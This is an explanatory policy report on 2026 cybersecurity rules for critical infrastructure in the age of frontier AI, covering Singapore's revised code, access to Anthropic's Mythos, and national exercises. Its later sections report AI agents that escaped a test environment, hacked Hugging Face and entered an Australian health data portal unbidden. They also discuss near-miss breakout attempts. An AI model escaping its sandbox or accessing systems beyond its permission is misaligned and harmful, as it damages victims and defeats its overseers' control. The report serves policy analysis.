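The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) announced the revised code on 22 July, giving its timing only as "the later part of this year" (*Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated*, 2026). CSA issued the code a week later, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026). It replaced the 2022 code immediately.

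CSA said it made the change because frontier AI leaves owners less time to fix flaws and because skilled intruders such as UNC3886 were already attacking critical systems. Some of the new rules predate Mythos. The government had announced the certification requirement in March, according to *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026). So Singapore would probably have tightened its rules in 2026 anyway, though perhaps not as quickly.

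The new code makes the whole board accountable, not just one knowledgeable director, and requires it to keep a written "cyber resilience framework" with four parts:

- **Risk tolerance:** a statement of how much cyber risk the organisation is willing to accept.
- **Mitigation:** oversight of the security budget and how managers spend it.
- **Transfer:** oversight of insurance and similar arrangements.
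- **Recovery:** a strategy that sets the longest time the organisation can be out of action after an attack.

The board must review all four at least once a year and record the review in its minutes. Directors must also take cybersecurity training every year, and senior managers must brief them on current threats every six months. Each briefing must cover attacks on the organisation or its sector since the previous briefing and explain whether the budget or the defences should change.

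The recovery strategy may prove the most useful part, because it requires a board to commit to a maximum outage time. If a water company's directors set that limit at eight hours, someone has to find out whether engineers can rebuild the control computers in that time. If the engineers need three days, the board has to pay for a faster method or admit that its limit is unrealistic.

The training may help less. A company's own expert can deliver it, so a security chief could teach directors how to judge the security chief's own work. Lowry and colleagues found this kind of circularity in American boards. One session a year is also unlikely to give directors the experience to ask good follow-up questions.

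Owners must also run an exercise based on a realistic attack at least once every 12 months, with the chief executive or another senior manager leading the crisis decisions. Their security staff must take part each year in a technical exercise organised by CSA or its partners. Owners have until 29 July 2028, more than two years after the Mythos announcement, to run the first exercise of their own under the code.

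### The systems next to the critical one

The 2022 code's mandatory requirements covered only systems designated as CII, but intruders can also get in through other systems connected to them. The revised code therefore extends some duties to interconnected systems, which are non-CII systems that the owner runs or controls and that communicate with the CII.

Many of these duties resemble what CSA recommended in its April advisory and May letter.

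| What CSA recommended in April or May | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| A second proof of identity for administrators | The same, for accounts on interconnected systems that can change settings |
| Closing dormant accounts and removing unnecessary access | The same, plus a review of every account at least once a year |
| Knowing which systems the organisation has | An inventory of interconnected systems, including their suppliers and internet links |
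| Dividing networks into segments | Segments based on risk, with firewalls between interconnected systems |
| Patching serious flaws urgently | Patching "in a timely manner", or compensating controls where this is not feasible |

The inventory would help find equipment like the contractor's forgotten server in the Northbank Water example, provided that whoever compiles it scans the network instead of just copying last year's list. The patching rule is vaguer. Stephenson Harwood's summary includes no limit in days, whereas CISA's directive sets one, so an owner could argue that 16 days is timely for an office system.

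The code is more specific about virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run many separate "virtual" computers. Owners must monitor the software that manages these computers, keep it on versions the maker still supports and patch it fully, or use compensating controls where they cannot. Anyone who takes over this software may be able to control every virtual computer on the machine, even if each has its own strong password.

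An owner must also help CSA install government-backed detection systems on parts of its network if the Commissioner requests it. Lee reported that a defence ministry centre had developed such a tool, which selected critical systems already used, and that the government planned to extend it to all 11 sectors. The tool could help detect attacks that patching cannot prevent, such as those using a zero-day. But a government tool with visibility into private companies' networks would also be an attractive target. Neither the ministry nor CSA appears to have published figures on how many intrusions the tool has caught.

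CSA plans to expand the code with technical guidance on simulating attacks, penetration testing (hiring specialists to try to break in) and threat hunting (searching a network for intruders that alarms have missed).

### The Cyber Trust mark

Existing CII owners have until 31 December 2027 to obtain the highest of the Cyber Trust mark's five levels, or an equivalent. New owners have 24 months from the date the Commissioner designates their system. Lee reported that the top level requires an organisation to be prepared in all 22 of the scheme's domains, such as governance and secure access, while lower levels cover fewer.

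The certificate covers the whole organisation, including office systems, for which the rest of the code mostly makes only recommendations. Firms that audit CII owners must also hold it. This makes sense because an auditor's files on a power company would be valuable to an attacker, but it could leave owners competing for a few qualified auditors in 2027.

Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, said leading makers of industrial equipment had also committed to obtaining the mark. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to hold senior management of CIIs responsible for future breaches* (2026), she expected it to show that both their practices and their products met a recognised standard. The claim about products seems too strong. Stephenson Harwood says assessors look at how an organisation manages security and at the systems it uses to deliver its products, so a manufacturer could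 do well in the assessment and still sell a controller with a serious flaw.

### Penalties

Disobeying a direction to comply with the code is an offence, though breaching the code alone is not. The maximum penalty, the same as for skipping an audit, is a fine of S$100,000, two years in prison or both, plus S$5,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

The initial fine of S$100,000 would not worry most large companies. It is a seventh of the S$700,000 that the fictional Northbank moved into its night shift. If Northbank refused to fund the shift, the maximum daily fine of S$5,000 would bring its total fines to S$700,000 after 120 days, but only once CSA had issued a direction and prosecutors had won a conviction. The Commissioner can also accept a payment of at most S$5,000 and drop the case if regulations list the offence as suitable for settlement, according to the Act's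 text on Singapore Statutes Online.

Owners can appeal to the minister against a provision of the code within 30 days of its issue, but they generally have to comply in the meantime. The Commissioner can also give them more time to obey a direction.

Individual directors have more reason to worry, because they can be personally guilty of a company offence that they should have known about. The code's briefings and minutes will make such knowledge easier to prove, because they record what each director was told and when, such as repeated warnings about an unprotected server.

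Suffering an attack is not an offence under the Act, although failing to report one can be, with the same maximum fine and prison term as disobeying a direction. GovInsider's title and CNA's *Senior management of critical information infrastructure owners 'directly accountable' for cybersecurity* (2026) could mistakenly suggest that executives will be held accountable for any successful attack.

Parliament has also approved a new power to seek civil penalties. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018 to update provisions* (2025), the Commissioner would need the Public Prosecutor's consent to seek them in court. Civil cases usually require less proof than criminal ones, so CSA might be more willing to bring them. This power was not among those that took effect in October 2025.

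### The cloud code and rules for suppliers

CSA promised to issue, by the end of 2026, a separate code for critical systems that run on commercial cloud services. Stephenson Harwood wrote on 4 September that this code had not yet been issued and that the main code gave no date for it. CSA does not appear to have issued it since.

From what CSA has announced, the cloud code will cover how owners set up, run and manage these systems. Owners will have to agree on security controls with their providers and will remain responsible if the controls are missing. CSA is writing companion guides with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure that will explain how to meet every requirement with each provider's settings. These guides could save a small security team weeks of work. The three companies know their products best, but they have a commercial interest in guides that recommend their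 own security services.

A CII owner may have little influence over a provider the size of Amazon. Separate regulations, in force since 13 July, apply to companies that use a critical system owned by someone else to deliver an essential service, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the part of the Act these regulations support, the company stays responsible and must get the system's owner to commit, for example by contract, to security standards comparable to those for CII.

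The other measure puts duties on data centre and cloud providers themselves. Singapore's government proposed licensing them in September (CNA, *Proposed licensing regimes to beef up security, sustainability of Singapore's data centres*, 2026). The bill, which Parliament passed a month later, replaces voluntary standards for major providers with mandatory ones (Zaidi, *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres*, 2026). The government wants to prevent a repeat of a 2023 outage that disrupted banking, payments and cash machines. As with the single supplier to ten banks, no bank can remove this risk by patching its own systems.

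Singapore has limited power over foreign suppliers. Since October 2025 the Commissioner of Cybersecurity has been able to designate a system located wholly abroad as critical information infrastructure, but Rahmat Lim & Partners pointed out that this does not allow the Cyber Security Agency to take enforcement action outside Singapore.

### MAS's guidelines on AI

On 7 October MAS also issued guidelines on managing AI risks, which apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the start dates as 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems and 7 October 2028 for controls over an AI system's whole life cycle. A bank that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can count it against the bank when assessing how well it manages risk.

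The guidelines concern the AI that banks use, so they matter for defence mainly when a bank uses AI for security. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that institutions answer for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. For example, if a bank bought a tool that disconnects any machine that appears to be under attack, and the tool mistakenly cut off the cash machines, the bank would still be accountable.

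MAS's November 2025 draft included testing, human oversight and cybersecurity among the life cycle controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). If the final version keeps them there, MAS will not expect banks to have these controls in place until two and a half years after the Mythos announcement. Banks that deploy defensive AI before then would be wise to adopt the controls early, since a badly controlled tool can take down a payment system.

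### Britain, the United States and Australia

In Britain, the binding rules are still going through Parliament. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI-powered threats and "loss-of-control" risks, which arise when an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend or cannot stop. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the changes would cover reducing AI-driven risk across essential services, reporting serious incidents and near misses, and reviewing serious incidents. Many details were still undecided.

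Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation" and said mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Baker's employer sells to the companies that would have to comply, but the questions about definitions are fair. It is unclear, for example, whether a fraudulent email to a hospital counts as an AI-powered attack if a criminal used a chatbot to polish it, and the hospital will rarely be able to tell that one was used. A duty to report every serious attack, whatever tools the attacker used, would be much easier to follow.

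The American executive order on AI is harder to classify, because it instructs federal agencies and does not by itself create duties for a private water company. In August, Orton (2026) wrote in *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* that the order could reshape security standards and funding for vulnerable essential services. The article discusses voluntary standards, financial incentives and the possibility of adapting the nuclear industry's security practices for other sectors. Incentives may help a small utility that wants better defences but cannot afford them, though they will do less for one whose managers see no problem. CISA's patching directive is also voluntary outside the federal government.

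Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre changed its description of AI from an "emerging technology risk" to a "dominant threat multiplier" in its 2026 annual risk review. According to Mills (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia*, the centre's main concern was that AI gives low-skilled attackers access to techniques that used to require expertise and money. The centre also wants operators to treat control over their own AI tools as part of personnel security. The review does not bind operators, though it can influence later rules.

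Mills also reports that the Australian Signals Directorate responded to more than 1,500 incidents in the year to June 2026, up 20%, and issued more than 4,400 warnings, up 80%. These figures do not show how much of the rise AI caused, and the number of warnings depends partly on how actively the agency looks for problems.

The same article says that an Australian framework from October requires critical infrastructure operators to report AI threats. This would put Australia ahead of Britain, but the claim needs confirmation because Mills does not name an act or regulation creating the duty, and describes the framework as a response to a review that was published after the framework.

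### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

In August the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government protect the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure, whereas all the measures above treat AI as a danger to essential services or as a tool for running them. The proposal covers the most capable models, the data centres and chips they run on, and the platforms through which customers use the models. It would make CISA the lead agency for the industry's cybersecurity.

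Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that many public and private services already depend on a handful of models, so one attack on the AI industry could spread across several sectors at once. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that Maksimov favoured CISA because it already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors and can coordinate across departments. Physical attacks are also a concern after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres.

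Designation in Singapore gives CII owners a list of duties and exposes them to prosecution, while in the United States it mainly brings a sector help, such as threat intelligence, security software and support after an attack, often for free. The proposal would therefore do more to protect AI companies than to restrain them. Protecting them could still benefit hospitals and power companies, because thieves who stole a frontier model could run it without the developer's safeguards. But CISA would have to divide its limited staff between AI developers, which are among the richest companies in the world, and water utilities that cannot afford a night shift.

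Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expected frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as IT. He also predicted a fight over who should lead, and noted that the space and cloud industries had already asked for similar recognition. If every industry that others depend on is labeled critical, the government will find the label of little use in deciding whom to help first.

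### Do binding rules help?

Most companies have not joined voluntary schemes such as Britain's Cyber Essentials. A binding rule also applies to boards that have ignored regulators' letters, and it helps security chiefs argue for a bigger budget because they can cite a legal deadline rather than a regulator's preference. Companies that spend heavily on security also have less reason to worry about competitors that save money by neglecting it.

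Rules can become outdated, though. Singapore's previous code lasted four years. In the first four months after CSA issued the new one, AI models defeated the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, and most of the new duties will not begin for another eight months. CSA can amend the code faster than most legislators could amend a statute, but it still has to give owners time to comply.

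CSA could also make a rule last longer by keeping it vague. A requirement for "timely" patching would still make sense in 2030, whereas a 14-day limit may soon be far too long. But a vague rule is difficult to enforce, because the owner and CSA can disagree in good faith about what it means. CISA's directive is a reasonable compromise, because its deadlines depend on questions that will probably still be the right ones when the models have changed.

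Another objection is that companies will produce documents without improving security. A board could satisfy much of Singapore's code by paying consultants for a framework, approving it once a year and recording the approval in the minutes. The exercises and the government's detection systems are harder to fake, since restoring a backup shows whether it works. CSA can also demand to see exercise reports within 30 days. It does not have to collect them routinely, which reduces paperwork but means that a poor report may go unread until after an attack.

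The burden is heaviest for small operators because many of the costs hardly depend on size. If training the board, planning exercises and maintaining the certificate cost S$300,000 a year, a utility with 300,000 customers would pay S$1 per customer, while one with 10,000 would pay S$30. This matters less in Singapore, where a single national agency supplies the water, than in the United States, which has tens of thousands of water systems, many of them tiny.

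Singapore's Parliament exempted smaller cloud and data centre providers from its planned incident-reporting duties because they are more sensitive to the cost of regulation. Exempting small water companies would be harder to justify because their customers usually cannot switch to another supplier. Shared services may help these companies more than an exemption would. Narayan said that the British government's central service for monitoring vulnerabilities had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Narayan did not say how much of the improvement came from the service, which covers government systems, where ministers can insist on repairs. Small utilities with a similar service would still need someone at each plant who could act on its warnings.

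## October 2026: governments ask AI developers for access and early warning

Singapore's new cybersecurity rules apply to major cloud providers and the owners of critical systems, but not to AI developers. Developers decide who can test a new model, and they may be the first to learn that one has broken into someone else's network, so regulators had to ask them for help. In the spring, regulators mainly wanted access to the models, to test them or use them for defence. By October they also wanted prompt warning of incidents, because an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system in June.

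### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are American, and only one is a bank. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It withheld the model from everyone else because it had not yet developed safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses.

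Starting with software makers made sense because one fix can protect thousands of customers. For example, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A water company with an OpenBSD firewall benefits from the fix even if it never uses Mythos.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. For most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional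 Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, including Australia, Japan, Belgium and New Zealand. The list is incomplete and does not include Singapore.

Access then changed several times within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing began | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations |
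| 2 June | Anthropic expanded the project | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met its security requirements |
| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers, because Anthropic switched both models off |
| 26 June | The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 | More than 100 American companies and institutions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | The public |
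| 6 October | Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security work | Security professionals whose applications Anthropic approves |

### The American order of 12 June

Mythos 5 was a newer version of Mythos, and Fable 5 was a model of the same class that Anthropic had released publicly. The American order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying, and called the order a misunderstanding (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

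The government cited national security. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If they were right, one of the groups that governments feared most had access to a model that Anthropic's restrictions had kept from Singapore's government.

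The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 four days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). According to a letter from the commerce secretary that DW described, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report any malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on how Anthropic releases future models. The secretary reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

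The US government therefore had a promise of early warning in June, while other governments were still seeking one in October. A presidential order, also issued in June, created a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

### What Singapore did without access

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), which had no access to Mythos in May, relied partly on published evaluations from bodies such as AISI, which did have access. MDDI also said it was working with partners that had access, but it did not name them or say what it had learned. Partners can explain how the model behaves on their own software, but that reveals little about a Singaporean power company's network.

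The ministry told Parliament that it did not assume it would "always have early access to every frontier model", and that it was building its own security tools to avoid depending on any single outside party.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June, the day of the American order. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported that the two would jointly develop ways to test AI models, including how safely they work in different languages, and share good practices. Microsoft is not a leading developer of frontier models, as IMDA acknowledged, but it sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Microsoft had already signed similar agreements with AISI and its American counterpart.

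The agreement may give Singapore better testing methods that will still be useful when models change, but it did not by itself provide a model to test. That day's events also showed that Microsoft cannot offer more access than a model's developer and the American government allow.

A more direct agreement followed on 14 October, when Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the digital ministry. It covers safety, model evaluation and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic and Singapore's AI safety institutions are to hold technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response (Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*). Such memoranda usually record intentions and cannot be enforced in court. This one's value will depend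 on whether Singapore's specialists can examine the next model like Mythos before attackers have something similar.

### The case for restricting access, and its costs

The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic wrote in June that many other companies would probably have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Attackers will not be able to exploit flaws that software makers fix before then, at least on machines whose owners install the patches.

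Senior Minister K Shanmugam defended access restrictions in October, even though his own government had been among those without access. "Would you give very powerful weapon systems to anyone?" he asked, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). The comparison is fair when applied to attackers. But unlike a missile, Mythos is very good at finding the weak points in a hospital's defences, so withholding it from the hospital makes those weak points harder to find.

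The American government's experience shows how serious a lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos model may be. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems, some of them within hours, according to an official cited in CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A government without the model could not run the same check. It might have found some of the flaws with older tools, but it could not know what it had missed.

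Restricting access also leaves most defenders waiting for the most advanced tools, which Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need. Even if the number were only 200,000, the 200 or so organisations in the June programme would be one in a thousand. Sudden restrictions also disrupt security teams, because they build their work around a model and often employ people of many nationalities. One commentator in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams" and encourage workarounds that are harder to monitor.

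Whether the delay is worth these drawbacks depends heavily on how many flaws defenders repair during it. By early June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. If most of those flaws are still open when rival models arrive, restricting access will have achieved little. Admitting thousands more organisations would not clear the backlog unless they also had people to write and install the repairs.

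Anthropic has since widened access. In August it made Mythos 5's security abilities available through security companies and set up a fund with $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a separate programme, open only to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments that lack money for security.

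Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. Applicants need a paid account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The new access is a clear improvement for a medium-sized power company with its own security team. But a small water utility that cannot staff a night shift has nobody to apply or to deal with what the model finds. It will gain more if the makers of its controllers and gateways use the model well.

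### An AI agent in an Australian government system

Governments first changed what they asked for in response to attacks that AI systems carried out without a criminal directing them. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to complete a task. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said that their AI had also hacked other organisations, according to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026).

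On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the Hugging Face incident with a statement on the opportunities and risks of AI agents. At the time, the Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had been inside one of its own systems five weeks earlier.

In that intrusion, on 18 June, the agent got into a public website for statistics on health spending and subsidised medicines, and reached systems behind it. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that it accessed public and non-public files. The government said these contained totals, not personal records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the website's defences had not been especially strong. He added that nobody had told the agent to break in, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'*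 (2026).

The direct harm was therefore small, and the government closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems. But ministers were angry that OpenAI had taken so long to report the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a department's general address. The government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the next day.

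A Singaporean power company must report a suspected advanced attacker within two hours, but OpenAI had no comparable duty to tell Australia sooner. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had already warned about this after the Hugging Face incident. He told SBS News, in *'Literally terrifying'*, that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

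A strict reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Even if OpenAI had told Australia within an hour of discovering the breach, at least six weeks would have passed since the intrusion, because OpenAI did not know about it before August. Australia's own agencies had not noticed the intrusion either. The government's inquiry will examine why, and whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime.

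### Singapore's request

Shanmugam made his request at Singapore International Cyber Week on 13 October. "We need to know something when it happens... in real time," he told reporters, according to Chee. He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and had attended a roundtable with officials from the United States, China, Australia, Estonia, Indonesia and other countries. Singapore and the other governments wanted early notice of incidents and information "of a certain quality".

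He said the companies showed "an attitude of cooperation" but the talks were "a work in progress". He announced no deadline, no definition of an incident and no penalty for failing to report one. OpenAI had said in September that it was introducing its own framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without permission. That may help, but a developer that writes its own framework can also decide which cases to report.

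For a recipient to be able to act on a notice, it should at least identify the affected system, the times of the intrusion, the flaw that the agent used, and whether the agent changed anything or left a way back in. OpenAI did share the flaw with Australia. Governments can also give every large developer the phone number of a duty officer who answers at night, so that no company has to use a general email address.

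In Parliament a week earlier, Alex Yam, a governing party MP, had asked whether developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, did not point to any such duty. He said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and that the government would keep reviewing its rules on reporting incidents. He also said that organisations could not "just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". Even a perfect agreement with developers would not cover criminals who adapt a public model, so CII owners would still have to detect those attacks themselves.

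Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister in charge of cybersecurity, told Parliament on 6 October that no government agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. Australia's government had received its first such report on 10 September.

### Near misses and response plans in Britain

Britain started from a stronger position because AISI had already tested Mythos in April. On 12 October the government said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the American government. The Cabinet Office also announced work on near-miss reporting, alongside its planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

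A near miss might be an agent that tries to leave its test environment but is blocked by a firewall. The attempt does no harm, but it shows that the agent would try to break out and that one more mistake could have let it succeed. Reports of near misses could have been valuable in the spring, when developers may have seen failed attempts before the successful ones, though no company has published a full record.

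Near misses are hard to regulate because usually only the developer can see them. A company that reports one risks bad publicity or an investigation, and would probably never be found out if it stayed silent. Australia's talk of criminal charges, even if justified, could make developers more reluctant to volunteer information. Britain could reduce this problem by treating companies that report near misses promptly and honestly more leniently than those that conceal them. The government had not settled any of these details in October and said it would work them out with Parliament, technical experts and the operators concerned.

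The NCSC and AISI are also studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than those it usually prepares for. If an agent broke into a supplier's network at 2 a.m. and reached 40 of its customers by 6 a.m., a response plan that began with a meeting of officials at 9 a.m. would be too late for most of them. If the agent runs on a developer's computers, the fastest remedy may be to have the developer switch it off, so a response plan needs to specify who can request this and how the developer will verify the request. If the attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer can stop it, and the victims have to disconnect their systems.

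### Singapore's new strategy

Shanmugam launched Singapore's Cybersecurity Strategy 2026 on the same day as his request to the AI companies. The strategy calls on the country to act earlier, on a national scale and as fast as attackers do, and to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). Acting earlier means continuously monitoring systems and hunting for intruders, to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity had also called for continuous checks in June.

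The government will strengthen the National Cybersecurity Command Centre, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore has run since 2024, to help it anticipate attacks, protect critical information infrastructure and coordinate the response to major incidents. The centre will also get a protective domain name service in 2027. A domain name service turns a website's name into the numerical address that a computer needs to reach it. A protective service refuses to look up sites known to carry malware or steal passwords, so an employee who clicks on a link to one gets an error message.

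This is a cheap way to protect many people at once, including those in small companies with no security staff. It does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in a remote-login gateway, and it cannot block a malicious site that nobody has identified yet. AI may worsen the second problem by helping criminals set up new sites faster.

The plan to use the best available models carries a risk because most of them are American, and in June the American government showed that it could cut off foreign users without notice. Singapore's home-built tools reduce that risk somewhat, but only if they keep working when a foreign supplier withdraws its model. Singapore's government has not said which models the tools run on. Downloadable models would be a safer basis because nobody can switch them off, though they lag some months behind the leading closed models.

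The government had promised in May to share its tools with CII owners. Teo said that by October, AI was helping to find vulnerabilities and detect threats in government systems and CII. She did not say how many owners were using the government's tools.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November. It kept paying pensions and benefits while many of its online services were down. Two days later it confirmed "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). The online platform for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, was back on 2 December, but services for pensions and disability payments were still offline, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.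 The department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some affected systems held personal information.

Ministers quickly linked the attack to AI, but their wording differed. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and character pointed to AI, then said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled it. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. Pat McFadden, the minister who runs the department, said the department believed that AI tools had enabled the attack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, collected these statements and noted that the government had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

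The public evidence is therefore thin. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have automated their work with ordinary scripts for decades. The "nature" of the attack might be stronger evidence, but nobody has described it. "AI-enabled" could mean that an agent carried out the whole intrusion, or that a criminal asked a chatbot to write one script. On the same day, Canada's government made a similar claim about an attack on its own networks, also without publishing evidence, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*.

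The claim is still plausible. The NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks shortly before, and investigators may have good reasons to keep their evidence secret while they look for the attackers. Stronger proof would be malware that queries an AI model, as PROMPTFLUX does, or a developer's records showing that someone used its model against the department. British investigators can look for the malware, but they need an AI company's help to get the records. If the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no such records exist.

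## November 2026: exercises and tool trials in energy, water, health and banking

A week before the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Singapore reported that its cyber defenders had practised against hundreds of AI agents in the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) runs CIDeX each November with the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). It is an example of sector testing, in which an authority has several operators test their defences together. The organisers have published a good deal about who takes part and what the attackers try to do, but almost nothing about how well the defenders perform. Singapore is also piloting AI security tools inside government and has not published the results.

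### How the exercise works

In the first CIDeX, in 2022, 55 defenders (the blue team) had to protect a water treatment plant, a water distribution plant and a power grid for two days. The attackers (the red team) came from DIS and CSA. They tried to poison the water, stop its distribution and cut off the power, according to *Digital and Intelligence Service takes part in first cyber defence exercise*, an account from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF).

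The plants were testbeds, working models of real systems that people can attack without harming the public. MINDEF's *Over 200 Participants Tackle Cyber Threats at Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2024* (2024) lists seven testbeds, for power, water, a gas pipeline, a 5G phone network, an airport, a railway and cloud services. Each came with an office network like that of a real operator.

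The office network matters because many attacks on industrial equipment start there. On the water testbed, for example, an attack might go like this:

1. The red team steals an employee's password and logs in to the office network.
2. It finds the computer that engineers use to program the plant's controllers.
3. It uses that computer to raise the chlorine dose.
4. It alters the reading on the operators' screen so that the dose still looks normal.

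The blue team could notice a login at an odd hour, an unusual connection from the office to the plant, or a difference between the chlorine reading on the screen and a test done by hand. A purely digital range can test the first two, but the third requires equipment that behaves like a water plant.

Participants train for six days before CIDeX. One 2024 participant, an IT analyst from the telecom operator StarHub, searched network data for unusual patterns alongside cybersecurity specialists (Foo, 2024, *Cyber Defenders Take On New Threats in Cloud and AI*). Four months later, the government began responding to UNC3886's intrusion into StarHub and three other operators. It is not public whether anyone used what they had learned at CIDeX.

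The exercise has grown since 2022, and AI's role in it has changed. The 2023 figures come from *National Cyber Defence Exercise Ramps Up Scale & Complexity* (2023), an article in the armed forces' magazine, Pioneer.

| Year | Participants | Systems or services under attack | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 100 | Water treatment, water distribution, power | None |
| 2023 | More than 200 | Included water distribution, a gas plant and an airport substation | None |
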